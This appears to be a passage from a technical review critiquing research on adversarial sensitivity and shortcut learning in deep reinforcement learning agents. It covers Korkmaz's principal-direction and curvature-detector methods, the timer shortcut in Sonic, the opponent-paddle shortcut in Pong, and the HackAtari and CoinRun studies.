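In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Korkmaz starts with the action *a*\* that the network prefers on a screen *s*. With π the softmax probabilities used for the pixel maps, the quantity

$$J(s')=-\log\pi(s',a^*)$$

rises as a nearby screen *s*′ weakens the network's support for *a*\*. The gradient *g* of *J* at *s* is the direction in which a slight change weakens that support fastest.

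Every screen has its own gradient. To find what the gradients *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ of a run have in common, Korkmaz looks for the vector *z* of length 1 with the largest average squared overlap with them:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\langle z,g_i\rangle^2=z^\top M z,\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$$

The matrix *M* has a row and a column for each input value. An eigenvector of *M* is a direction that *M* stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. For any *z* of length 1, *z*ᵀ*Mz* is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it is largest when *z* is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Korkmaz calls this eigenvector the *principal non-Lipschitz direction*, shortened here to "principal direction". A Lipschitz function has a fixed limit on how fast it can change.

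Suppose a game has only two pixels and a run contains two screens. On one screen the network prefers "down" and the gradient is (2, 1). On the other it prefers "up" and the gradient is (−2, 1). Then

$$M=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and the principal direction is (1, 0), which changes only the first pixel. Averaging the two gradients would give (0, 1) and miss the more important pixel, because its effects on the two screens cancel out.

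Squaring prevents the cancellation but also discards the sign. Brightening the first pixel weakens "down" on one screen and strengthens "up" on the other, so adding the principal direction to every screen might change the action on only some of them. The 2024 paper does not measure an agent's score with the principal direction added to its screens, so it does not establish that this is a high-sensitivity direction under Korkmaz's 2022 definition.

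*Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies this test to a CIFAR-10 image classifier, using the same kind of matrix, which comes from the study of uncertainty in physical models. A perturbation built from the matrix's leading eigenvectors changed the classifier's answers far more often than a random vector did. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) did a related calculation on the hidden layers of ImageNet classifiers. Using 64 photographs, and changing each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness steps, they found a single perturbation that changed the VGG-19 network's label for 60% of 50,000 photographs. It also worked on other networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that this is because all such networks learn to detect edges and the perturbations add edge-like noise, in which case the networks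 share a feature that people also use.

### Undecided states count most

The length of each gradient matters a great deal, because *M* depends on its square. If the agent has two actions, *a*\* and *b*, the gradient is

$$g=\frac{\pi(s,b)}{T}\,\nabla\big[Q(s,b)-Q(s,a^*)\big]$$

where *T* is the softmax temperature. The factor π(*s*, *b*) is largest when the network has almost no preference between the two actions.

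In two earlier examples from Pong, the Q-values were 0.6 and −0.5 on one screen, and 0.412 and 0.411 on another, where the ball had just left the paddle. At *T* = 1, the rejected action has a probability of 0.25 on the first screen and 0.50 on the second. If the screens are otherwise alike, the second counts four times as much in *M*, although a wrong move there hardly lowers the expected return. At *T* = 0.1, it counts almost 900 million times as much. The principal direction may therefore mainly describe moments when the agent's choice hardly matters. Korkmaz's earlier definition, which was based on return, avoided this problem.

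A simple remedy is to scale every gradient to length 1 before building the matrix, so that each screen counts equally. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) does this, and also offers a proof of why leading eigenvectors make good perturbations for classifiers. An experimenter could also weight each screen by how damaging a wrong move there would be.

### Comparing two runs

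To compare the screens *S* of one run with the screens *S*′ of another, Korkmaz defines the *feature correlation quotient*:

$$\Lambda(S',S)=\frac{z_{S'}^\top\,M_S\,z_{S'}}{z_S^\top\,M_S\,z_S}$$

Here *z* is the principal direction of each run. The numerator is the first run's average squared sensitivity along the second run's direction, and the denominator is the highest value any direction reaches in the first run. The quotient therefore lies between 0 and 1.

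In the two-pixel game, suppose a second run has the principal direction (0.8, 0.6). The numerator is 4 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.36 = 2.92 and the denominator is 4, so the quotient is 0.73. If the second run's direction were (0, 1), the quotient would be 0.25, even though that direction is perpendicular to (1, 0). If both eigenvalues were 4, the quotient would be 1 for every direction. The quotient compares amounts of sensitivity, so "feature correlation" is a misleading name for it.

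Korkmaz collected each set of screens over ten episodes. The first row of the table compares two ordinary runs of the same standard agent, and the other rows compare an ordinary run with one in which the agent saw altered screens. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest input that would change the action. Nesterov momentum takes many small gradient steps, each carrying over some of the previous movement.

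| Alteration | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Elastic-net | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Compression | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
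| Perspective | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The baseline for Pong is surprisingly low. The quotient is always at least the squared cosine of the angle between the two principal directions, so in Pong they are typically at least 45 degrees apart, even though both come from the same agent playing the same game on unaltered screens. If the principal direction were a feature that the agent had learned, it should not depend so heavily on which ten episodes Korkmaz recorded.

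A likely cause is that a few screens with very long gradients dominate the matrix. A gradient ten times as long as usual counts as much as a hundred ordinary ones, and each run may contain different such screens. The cause can't be a harmless swap between two equally important directions, because that would leave the quotient near 1. For comparison, Khrulkov and Oseledets needed only 16 photographs to find a perturbation that fooled VGG-19 on 56% of images. In Freeway, by contrast, the principal direction is almost the same from run to run, so a large drop there needs an explanation.

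### Why the quotient falls

Korkmaz attributes the drops below the baseline to changes in the agent's non-robust features. There are at least two simpler explanations.

An agent that sees altered screens plays differently, so it reaches different states. For example, a Pong agent that loses every point spends its games in states that a winning agent never reaches. The baseline accounts for the game's ordinary randomness but not for this difference in states. A better control would record an ordinary run, alter the recorded screens, and compute the gradients again, so that only the screens differed.

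Rotating the screen also moves the objects that the agent responds to. If an agent is sensitive to marks near its paddle, the sensitive pixels move with the paddle, and the quotient falls even though the agent still responds to the same marks. The Freeway figures fit this explanation quite well, since the quotient stays at 0.87 and 0.91 under brightness changes and compression, which leave everything in place, but falls to 0.14 under rotation. Movement can't be the whole explanation, because blur moves nothing and still lowers the quotient to 0.27. Rotating the principal direction back before the comparison would remove the effect of movement.

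The quotient also tells us little about how badly an agent will play. In Pong, compression leaves it at the baseline, to four decimal places, although Korkmaz had earlier found that compression ruins a standard agent's score in that game. (A match this exact could also be a slip in the table.)

Korkmaz suggests that the quotient could help to tell different kinds of perturbation apart, but it would need to be calibrated for each game, and perhaps for each agent, because the order of the perturbations changes from game to game. Among the computed perturbations, for example, Carlini-Wagner shifts the principal direction least in Freeway and most in RoadRunner and Pong.

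### Sensitivity without usefulness

The principal direction has one value per input pixel, so Korkmaz can display it as a picture. In Pong it is strongest in the strip where the agent's paddle moves, with positive values in the centre and negative values around the edge. Compression produces a similar picture with the signs reversed, but the reversal doesn't matter because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. A human player also watches that strip, so the picture fits an agent that is sensitive to its paddle and the ball at least as well as one that relies on a hidden pattern.

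The matrix *M* cannot support Korkmaz's claim that this direction reveals non-robust features, because it contains no information about usefulness. Cui and colleagues draw a contrast with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the *data* vary most. *M* measures only how strongly the network responds to a change in each direction, even if real screens never vary in that direction, as with the black border.

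The first step of the test proposed earlier is to calculate how strongly a direction is present in each unaltered screen, and Korkmaz already had the data to do this. If the result is the same on every screen, the direction cannot predict anything.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar measurement on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. It identifies 200 directions along which the boundary between two labels curves strongly around many different images. Noise along these directions caused far more errors than noise along the rest. The next table gives the share of each change's squared length that lies along the 200 directions.

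| Change to an image | Share along the 200 directions |
|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 41% |
| Random noise | 6% |
| Difference between two photographs | 1% |

Real photographs hardly differ along the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive. These directions can still be useful, because a measurement can vary very little and still predict the label, like *x*₂ in the example with two measurements. Usefulness therefore has to be tested separately from sensitivity and variation in the data.

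The agent study also reports only the leading direction, not how far its eigenvalue exceeds the others. *Universal adversarial perturbations* reports the equivalent figures for CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Those figures fall off quickly, which suggests that a small set of directions accounts for much of the classifier's fragility. Without such figures for agents, readers can't tell whether the one direction pictured accounts for most of an agent's sensitivity or a small fraction of it.

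### Adversarially trained agents and swings over time

Korkmaz also computed principal directions for SA-DDQN agents. They are concentrated on a few small areas of the screen, in different places from those of standard agents, and Korkmaz calls the two sets "disjoint". This result contradicts the 2022 paper's conclusion that standard and adversarially trained agents share exactly the same high-sensitivity directions.

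The concentration matches the pixel maps and probably has the same cause. Korkmaz also reports that the principal directions of SA-DDQN agents have a more even Fourier spectrum. The more even spectrum is largely the same finding as the concentration, since a single bright dot has equal strength at every frequency.

It is harder to tell whether the directions are unusually far apart. Korkmaz compares the two kinds of agent by eye and does not calculate the quotient between them. As with the pixel maps, Korkmaz does not compare two standard agents trained separately. The principal direction in Pong varies so much between runs of one agent that two such agents might also look "disjoint".

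Korkmaz also measured how sensitivity varies during play, recording the squared length of the gradient on each screen in RoadRunner, Freeway and Pong. In RoadRunner and Freeway, this value varied much more for the adversarially trained SA-DDQN agent than for the standard one, with sharp peaks that Korkmaz calls "extreme instability". Korkmaz makes no such claim for Pong.

However, Korkmaz standardised the gradients before plotting them, so the plots show how far each agent departs from its own usual level, not which agent is more sensitive. Suppose a standard agent's squared gradient length stays between 8 and 12, while an SA-DDQN agent's is usually 0.1 with occasional peaks of 2. The SA-DDQN agent's sensitivity jumps twentyfold but always stays well below the standard agent's.

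Successful adversarial training could produce this pattern. The SA-DDQN penalty encourages a wide gap between the Q-value of the preferred action and those of the other actions, which makes the gradient of *J* small. The gradient stays large only on screens where the gap is still narrow. If this is the cause, the peaks should fall mostly on actions that the network's certificates don't cover. RoadRunner would be a good game to test this on, because many of its actions are uncertified.

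Recent measurements on image classifiers also give a more favourable picture of adversarial training. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial training moves the boundary between labels further from ordinary images and flattens it, across different network designs and random starting weights. This does not contradict Korkmaz's result, because a network can have flat boundaries and still respond more steeply on some screens than on others. But it gives no reason to expect adversarial training to make networks more erratic.

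### Detecting a perturbed screen from curvature

In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen use the same *J* to judge whether someone has perturbed the screen an agent sees.

1. It computes the gradient *g* of *J* on the current screen *s*.
2. It takes a small step η = ε·sign(*g*)/‖*g*‖, which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises *J*.
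3. It compares the actual value of *J* after the step with the value that a straight line along the gradient would predict.

The difference is the test statistic:

$$C(s)=J(s+\eta)-\big[J(s)+g\cdot\eta\big]\approx\tfrac12\,\eta^\top H\eta$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how *J* curves. *C*(*s*) is negative if *J* bends downwards from the straight line and positive if it bends upwards.

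For example, suppose the straight line predicts that *J* will rise from 0.30 to 0.50, but *J* rises only to 0.44. *C*(*s*) is then −0.06. Suppose this is also the average on clean screens, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If *J* rises to 0.52 on another screen with the same prediction, *C*(*s*) is +0.02, which is four standard deviations from the average. The detector flags that screen if the threshold is lower than four.

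The detector needs only one gradient and two evaluations of the network per screen. Calculating the full Hessian would be impractical during play, because with 28,224 input values it has nearly 800 million entries. The detector first needs a clean run to establish the usual average and spread, but it needs no examples of attacks.

### Why a search might leave a trace

The reasoning behind the detector is that someone who perturbs a screen usually searches for the perturbation. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen assume that the search looks for a screen near the original *s*₀ that minimises

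$$F(s)=J_\tau(s)+D(s)$$

where *J*<sub>τ</sub> is low when the network prefers the attacker's target action τ, and *D* grows with the distance from *s*₀. If the search ends at a local minimum, *F* cannot curve downwards in any direction there. So if the curvature of *D* is at most *b*, the curvature of *J*<sub>τ</sub> must be at least −*b* in every direction. For *D* = ‖*s* − *s*₀‖², *b* is 2.

Clean screens have no such limit, because training adjusts the network's weights, not the screens. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen therefore expect *J* to curve downwards more strongly on clean screens. Their argument for this is informal, and the proposition covers only perturbed screens.

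In their experiments with DDQN agents, *C*(*s*) was generally negative and varied little across clean screens, and it was clearly higher on perturbed ones. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across seven games, with the threshold set so that 1% of clean screens cause a false alarm. The noise test measures how much *J* changes under a small random perturbation. The odds test, which other researchers designed for classifiers, measures how noise changes the relative support for different outputs.

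| Perturbation | Curvature detector | Noise test | Odds test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.4–100% | 41.3–99.0% | 26.4–91.1% |
| Fast gradient sign, repeated with momentum | 91.0–100% | 47.0–99.1% | 49.9–92.9% |
| Nesterov momentum | 86.5–100% | 57.4–99.7% | 51.7–92.5% |
| DeepFool | 86.0–99.6% | 26.8–93.6% | 23.4–61.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.3–98.8% | 11.9–78.5% | 0.4–11.8% |
| Elastic-net | 68.7–94.3% | 21.2–74.3% | 1.4–21.0% |

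The curvature detector beats the alternatives in almost every case, by a wide margin for the last two perturbations. When Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen adapted the perturbations to the detector, it caught fewer of them but remained useful. If an agent makes 15 decisions per second in a game, a false-alarm rate of 1% still means a false alarm about every seven seconds, so a practical system would probably have to combine evidence from several screens. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists other detectors for agents, including one by Tekgul and colleagues that uses the distribution of an agent's actions.

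### Is the local minimum the reason?

The detector works well, but the results do not fully fit the theory. The fast gradient sign method is the easiest to detect, and the Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net methods are the hardest. The theory suggests the opposite, because the latter two explicitly minimise a sum like *F*, while the fast gradient sign method takes a single step and does not search for a minimum. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that any method with a distance limit implicitly solves a similar problem. That may explain why the detector catches single-step perturbations, but not why it catches them more often.

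Alternatively, the detector may partly measure the network's confidence, because the formula for η divides by the length of the gradient and so makes the step longer where the gradient is shorter. On a screen where the network strongly prefers one action, the gradient of *J* is short, so the detector takes a long step and *J* can depart further from the straight line. If a perturbation leaves the network less certain, the step is shorter and *C*(*s*) moves closer to zero, even if the curvature is unchanged. Comparing clean and perturbed screens with gradients of equal length would show how much of the gap is due to curvature.

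The proposition also fits the usual Atari networks poorly. These networks are piecewise linear, as earlier work on classifiers described. Within each piece, the Q-values are linear in the pixels, so the curvature of *J* is never negative, on clean or perturbed screens, and the proposition's lower bound holds trivially. The negative values on clean screens must come from bends between pieces, which the proof doesn't cover. The agents' networks are therefore not linear over steps of this size, which limits Korkmaz's claim that agents learn an approximately linear structure.

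### Curvature in classifiers, and faults that leave the same trace

Fawzi and colleagues had already built a curvature detector for image classifiers. They averaged the curvature of the boundaries between labels and found that it usually has opposite signs near ordinary and perturbed images. Using the sign alone, they correctly identified 93% to 97% of images on two CIFAR-10 networks. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate and recovered the original label of 92% of perturbed images. It became less accurate when the perturbations were two or five times larger, because it depends on the shape of the boundary very close to the image. Paiton and colleagues also find that boundaries near ordinary images tend to have negative curvature in networks with standard training.

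They found that adversarial training flattens the boundaries, so a detector that relies on curvature may have a weaker signal in adversarially trained agents. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested only agents with standard training.

*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) shows that perturbations that fool a classifier on many images lie along directions in which the decision boundary curves strongly towards the images, although the method for computing them does not search for curvature. Nobody appears to have checked whether an agent's decision boundaries also curve strongly along its principal direction.

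Even if the theory of local search is right, it describes only how a perturbation was made, not what it contains. Nakkiran also used local search, and his perturbations fooled one classifier but contained nothing that another could use. They could well produce the same curvature gap as perturbations that contain useful patterns. Running a curvature detector on both kinds would settle this for classifiers. If it caught them equally often, the gap could not be evidence of non-robust features.

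For agents, the rotated screens and the directions taken from other games would be a good test of the theory. Both can ruin an agent's play, but neither comes from a search around the agent's current screen. If the detector flagged them as often as perturbations found by such a search, it would be responding to something other than the trace of a search, perhaps to screens unlike those in training.

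## Agents that follow the scoreboard or the opponent

Several other research groups have started from a cue on the screen, such as a timer or the opponent's paddle, rather than from a network's sensitivity. They showed that the cue correlates with success in training, then removed or altered it. Their results are much better evidence that agents depend on cues people would not use than any high-sensitivity direction is. However, most of these cues are easy to see, so they are shortcuts rather than non-robust features.

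### Playing Sonic from the timer

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which a character runs through levels from left to right. The reward is the character's progress to the right. The agents trained on 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, then played 11 new levels.

A *saliency map* marks the parts of the screen that most influence a network's output. For these agents, it highlighted the scoreboard in the top left corner, which includes a timer. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it also reached 5,000. Because the same actions always have the same results in a given level, an agent can use the timer alone to select the next move in a memorised sequence. This is much like the agents that Machado and colleagues worried about, which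 could replay a sequence without looking at the screen at all.

This experiment shows directly that the cue is useful in training. It is somewhat like the relabelling experiment on classifiers, because in both a new network learned the task from the suspect pattern alone. However, those classifiers succeeded on new photographs, while the scoreboard agent succeeded only on the levels it had practised.

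Song and colleagues tested whether the scoreboard harms ordinary agents by covering it with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the standard Atari network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the deeper network from the IMPALA training system. These modest gains are probably real, since the standard deviation between training runs was about 40. The agents could still memorise the levels in other ways. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character advances and so indicate how far it has come.

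### Why training cannot tell the two solutions apart

Song and colleagues call this failure *observational overfitting* and describe it with a simple model. The game has a true state *s*, such as the positions of all the objects. What the agent sees in level θ is

$$\phi_\theta(s)=h\big(f(s),\,g_\theta(s)\big)$$

where *f* displays the state in the same way in every level, *g*<sub>θ</sub> displays it in a way that changes from level to level, and *h* combines the two into one picture. In Sonic, *f* would correspond to the character and the enemies, and *g*<sub>θ</sub> to the scenery. The rules of the game are the same in every level, so an agent that used only *f* would play equally well everywhere. The damage from relying on *g*<sub>θ</sub> is the *generalisation gap*, the average return on the training levels minus the average over all possible levels.

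The mathematics is clearest for a linear control problem, in which the next state depends linearly on the current state and action, the cost is quadratic, and the best action is a fixed matrix *P* times the state. The agent sees the state twice, once through a fixed matrix *W*<sub>c</sub> and once through a random matrix *W*<sub>θ</sub> that belongs to the level. Both matrices preserve all the information in *s*. With only one training level, every policy matrix of the form

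$$K=\big[\;\alpha\,P\,W_c^\top\;\;\;(1-\alpha)\,P\,W_\theta^\top\;\big]$$

produces the action α*Ps* + (1 − α)*Ps* = *Ps*, which is the best one. The reward is therefore the same whether the agent uses the permanent display (α = 1), the temporary one (α = 0) or a mixture.

Suppose the state is a single number *s* and the best action is also *s*. The permanent display shows *s*, while the temporary one shows *s* in some levels and −*s* in others. The agent's action is a weighted sum of the two displays. If it trains only on a level where both show *s*, any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect play. Gradient training that starts from zero raises both weights equally and stops at 0.5 each. In a level where the temporary display shows −*s*, this agent computes 0.5*s* − 0.5*s* = 0 and does nothing. An agent with all its weight on the temporary display would output −*s*, the opposite of the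 best action. If training includes one level of each kind, only a weight of 1 on the permanent display and 0 on the temporary one gives perfect play in both.

For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot remove the harmful component. In their experiments on the full problem, the permanent display had 100 values by default and the temporary display had 1,000. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the temporary display's size.

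How much an agent relies on a shortcut also depends partly on its network's architecture. Adding linear layers reduced the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can represent only what a single layer can. In another test, convolutional networks saw only the temporary display, so they could succeed only by memorising each level. The standard Atari network memorised 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network memorised two but not five, and a larger version of it could not memorise even two, so bigger networks do not necessarily memorise more.

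### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used agents that people can inspect to find a shortcut in Pong that researchers had overlooked for years. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree. In one Pong state, the tree chose the action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

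The explanation is that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random player play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue. The correlation could be lower when a good agent plays, because it wins points exactly when the opponent fails to reach the ball.

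Delfosse and colleagues then tested agents trained on ordinary Pong in a version where the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. Both the ordinary deep agents and the inspectable ones fell to about the level of random play, no longer able to return the ball even though it was in full view.

Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining fixed the problem. The new agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see the opponent, and they also played well when the opponent was invisible. The ball and the agent's own paddle therefore provide enough information to win, and the original agents had relied on the opponent unnecessarily.

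### Changing the cue and watching the agent

Saliency maps would not have exposed the problem. The maps for the deep Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one might expect of agents that play for good reasons. They correctly marked the opponent's paddle, which did matter, but they showed only where the network was sensitive. An observer had to supply the reason. Korkmaz's pixel maps have the same limitation.

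Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that the explanations drawn from them are often subjective and impossible to falsify. They proposed testing each explanation by asking how the agent would act if the game were different, and applied this test to three kinds of map on Atari games. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it. The Sonic study used its map properly, since the map only suggested that the scoreboard mattered and later experiments tested the idea.

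To establish what an agent uses, an experimenter has to change one cue, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the behaviour changes with it. In Pong, the most informative change is one that makes the two cues disagree:

| Ball | Opponent's paddle | Agent that follows the ball | Agent that follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Down | Down |
| Low | High | Down | Up |
| Low | Invisible | Down | Unpredictable |

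Both agents act alike in the first row, which covers almost all ordinary play. Making the opponent invisible produces the third row, but the agent might then fail only because the screen is unlike any in training, as it might on a rotated screen. The second row is a cleaner test because both paddles and the ball are present as usual.

A second modified game, LazyEnemy, comes close to this. The opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the ball comes back towards it, so the opponent's height shows where the ball started, not where it is now. An agent that follows the opponent would still catch flat shots but miss steep ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), DQN fell from 19 to −15 and PPO from 18 to −15, while a random player scores about −21. Agents that saw only masks marking the objects, including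 the opponent, fell from 18 or 19 to 12, so an agent can evidently have the shortcut available without depending on it completely.

These results are scores, so we can't tell from them whether the agent moved its paddle where the opponent's position would send it. A researcher could test this by pausing the game, moving the opponent's paddle up and down, and recording the agent's choice each time. Still, the high correlation, the decision tree and the two modified games together make a strong case that many Pong agents rely on the opponent.

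### Simpler games, agents and people

LazyEnemy is one of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games in the HackAtari collection. Blüml and colleagues created these variations by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. Most variations should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They argue that if a person does as well as before but an agent's performance collapses, the agent had learned a shortcut rather than the task.

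To check that the changes make the games simpler, the researchers recruited people online and kept data from 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes, and then played a variation for another 15. The table shows scores in both versions.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
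| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
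| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the study's 15 games and did worse in BankHeist and Ms. Pac-Man. Most agents lost more than half their score in most games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, did so in 10 of the 15.

People's results are harder to compare with the agents' than they appear. In Pong, a DQN agent that has lost its shortcut scores −15, about what people scored in the *original* game. Blüml and colleagues measure change relative to how far a player was above random play, and a player who starts near random play has few points to lose. By this measure, people improved by 55% in Pong, from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, while DQN declined by 86%, from 39.6 to 5.6. People also played the variation last, when they had the most practice, and a sample instruction page for Freeway states that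 the cars have stopped. The study shows convincingly that people can handle the changes, but it shows much less about which cues they use, because in several games they could hardly play.

The larger problem is that a drop in score does not reveal a shortcut unless one knows which cue the agent relied on. In Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues had found that punching monkeys earns more points than climbing to rescue the baby kangaroo, the official aim. An agent that learned to punch monkeys maximised its reward correctly, but it has nothing to do once the monkeys are gone. In Freeway, an agent may have learned to wait for cars to pass, so it may keep waiting when a car is parked. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes between agents that generalise badly because a misleading signal accompanied progress and agents that do so because they overfitted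 to the limited part of the game's dynamics they explored. In Breakout, a red paddle might lower the score simply because it looks unfamiliar, as a blurred screen does.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their results support that conclusion only for Pong, because the cue there is known, its usefulness has been measured, and the variation targets it. For the other games, the results support the weaker claim that the agents' skills are very narrow.

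Pong is also the game where IMPALA stands out, with a drop of only three points. This would fit the finding that IMPALA's network memorises less. The architecture may help, but this comparison cannot show it, because IMPALA's ordinary Pong score is only 9 and the PPO agents, which did collapse, may have had an IMPALA-style network too. The appendix describes them that way, while the main text gives them the standard network. In Sonic, the IMPALA network gained at least as much as the standard one from hiding the scoreboard, so it can certainly learn shortcuts too.

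### More varied levels

In the linear example, a second training level was enough to remove the shortcut. *Understanding RL Vision*, an article in Distill, reports what happens inside a network as the number of training levels grows. The network plays CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin at the end of each level. A program can generate as many new levels as the researchers want.

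They first studied an agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels. They grouped the activations in the third of the network's five convolutional layers into a few features, then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the network's estimate of success. Several features corresponded to recognisable things, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

This is also a kind of map, so the researchers tested it by editing the network's weights by hand to make the agent blind to one feature. They then counted how often each hazard caused the agent to fail a level.

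| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit affected almost only the hazard it was aimed at. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the rise from 0.12% to 0.97%. In the control (last row), an agent that cannot see buzzsaws at all fails because of them in 32% of levels, so the edit removed well under half of the original agent's ability to detect them. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and no saliency map could have shown how much these contribute.

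The researchers then trained agents on fixed sets of levels, two for each set size. Two people rated whether eight features of each network consistently picked out the same objects and affected the estimate of success in a sensible way. The figures below are averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
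| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. With only 100 training levels, the network's estimate of success rose smoothly through each level, as though it had memorised how much time was left, and its features concentrated on irrelevant background objects. Something very similar happened in Sonic.

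The researchers propose a *diversity hypothesis*, which they call "highly unproven", that interpretable features tend to form if and only if the training data are varied enough. The ratings are rough. They ranged from 4% to 53% for the networks trained on 100 levels. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from other clues, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The completion rates are much more reliable, and they show that agents trained on few levels depend on things that do not carry over to new levels.

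Training on varied levels removes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in some of them. In CoinRun, the coin is at the end of every level, so adding more levels doesn't help. Delfosse and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which other researchers moved the coin after training, and the agents headed for the end of the level and missed the coin. Similarly, the positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball would stay correlated however many games of ordinary Pong an agent played.

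### How shortcuts compare with non-robust features

Blüml and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues for documenting shortcut learning in image classifiers. Shortcuts and non-robust features overlap, since both are cues that predict success in training, that people don't need, and that someone who knows about them can use against the network. The definition of usefulness for image features also applies to Pong. If the ball's height replaces the label, with the same rescaling as for image features, the usefulness of the opponent's height is its correlation with the ball's height, 0.996.

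However, no faint change can reverse these cues. Moving the opponent's paddle alters only a small part of the screen, but it changes those pixels by far more than 1/255. Anyone watching would see the paddle move, and the Sonic timer is just as visible.

The timer helps only in levels the agent has trained on, so it may not be a useful feature across all possible levels. The opponent's paddle in Pong is more like the fragile patterns in photographs, because it predicts the ball's height in every ordinary game and fails only when someone changes the program.

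*Understanding RL Vision* describes a failed attempt to generate images that would strongly activate particular features of a CoinRun network. The method works well on ImageNet classifiers, but here it produced only clouds of colour. The paper proposes that the network recognises objects by small configurations of pixels, which work on the game's few patterns and behave unpredictably on anything else. Such cues could be both predictive and fragile, which would make them candidates for non-robust features in an agent. But the paper offers this only as an explanation for the failed method, and it does not test whether faint changes to those pixels would mislead the agent.

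Different changes trigger the two weaknesses, so a defence against one may not help with the other. For example, an agent could follow the opponent's paddle in every game of Pong even if all its actions were certified against changes of 1/255 per pixel.

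## Robot policies built on pretrained vision models

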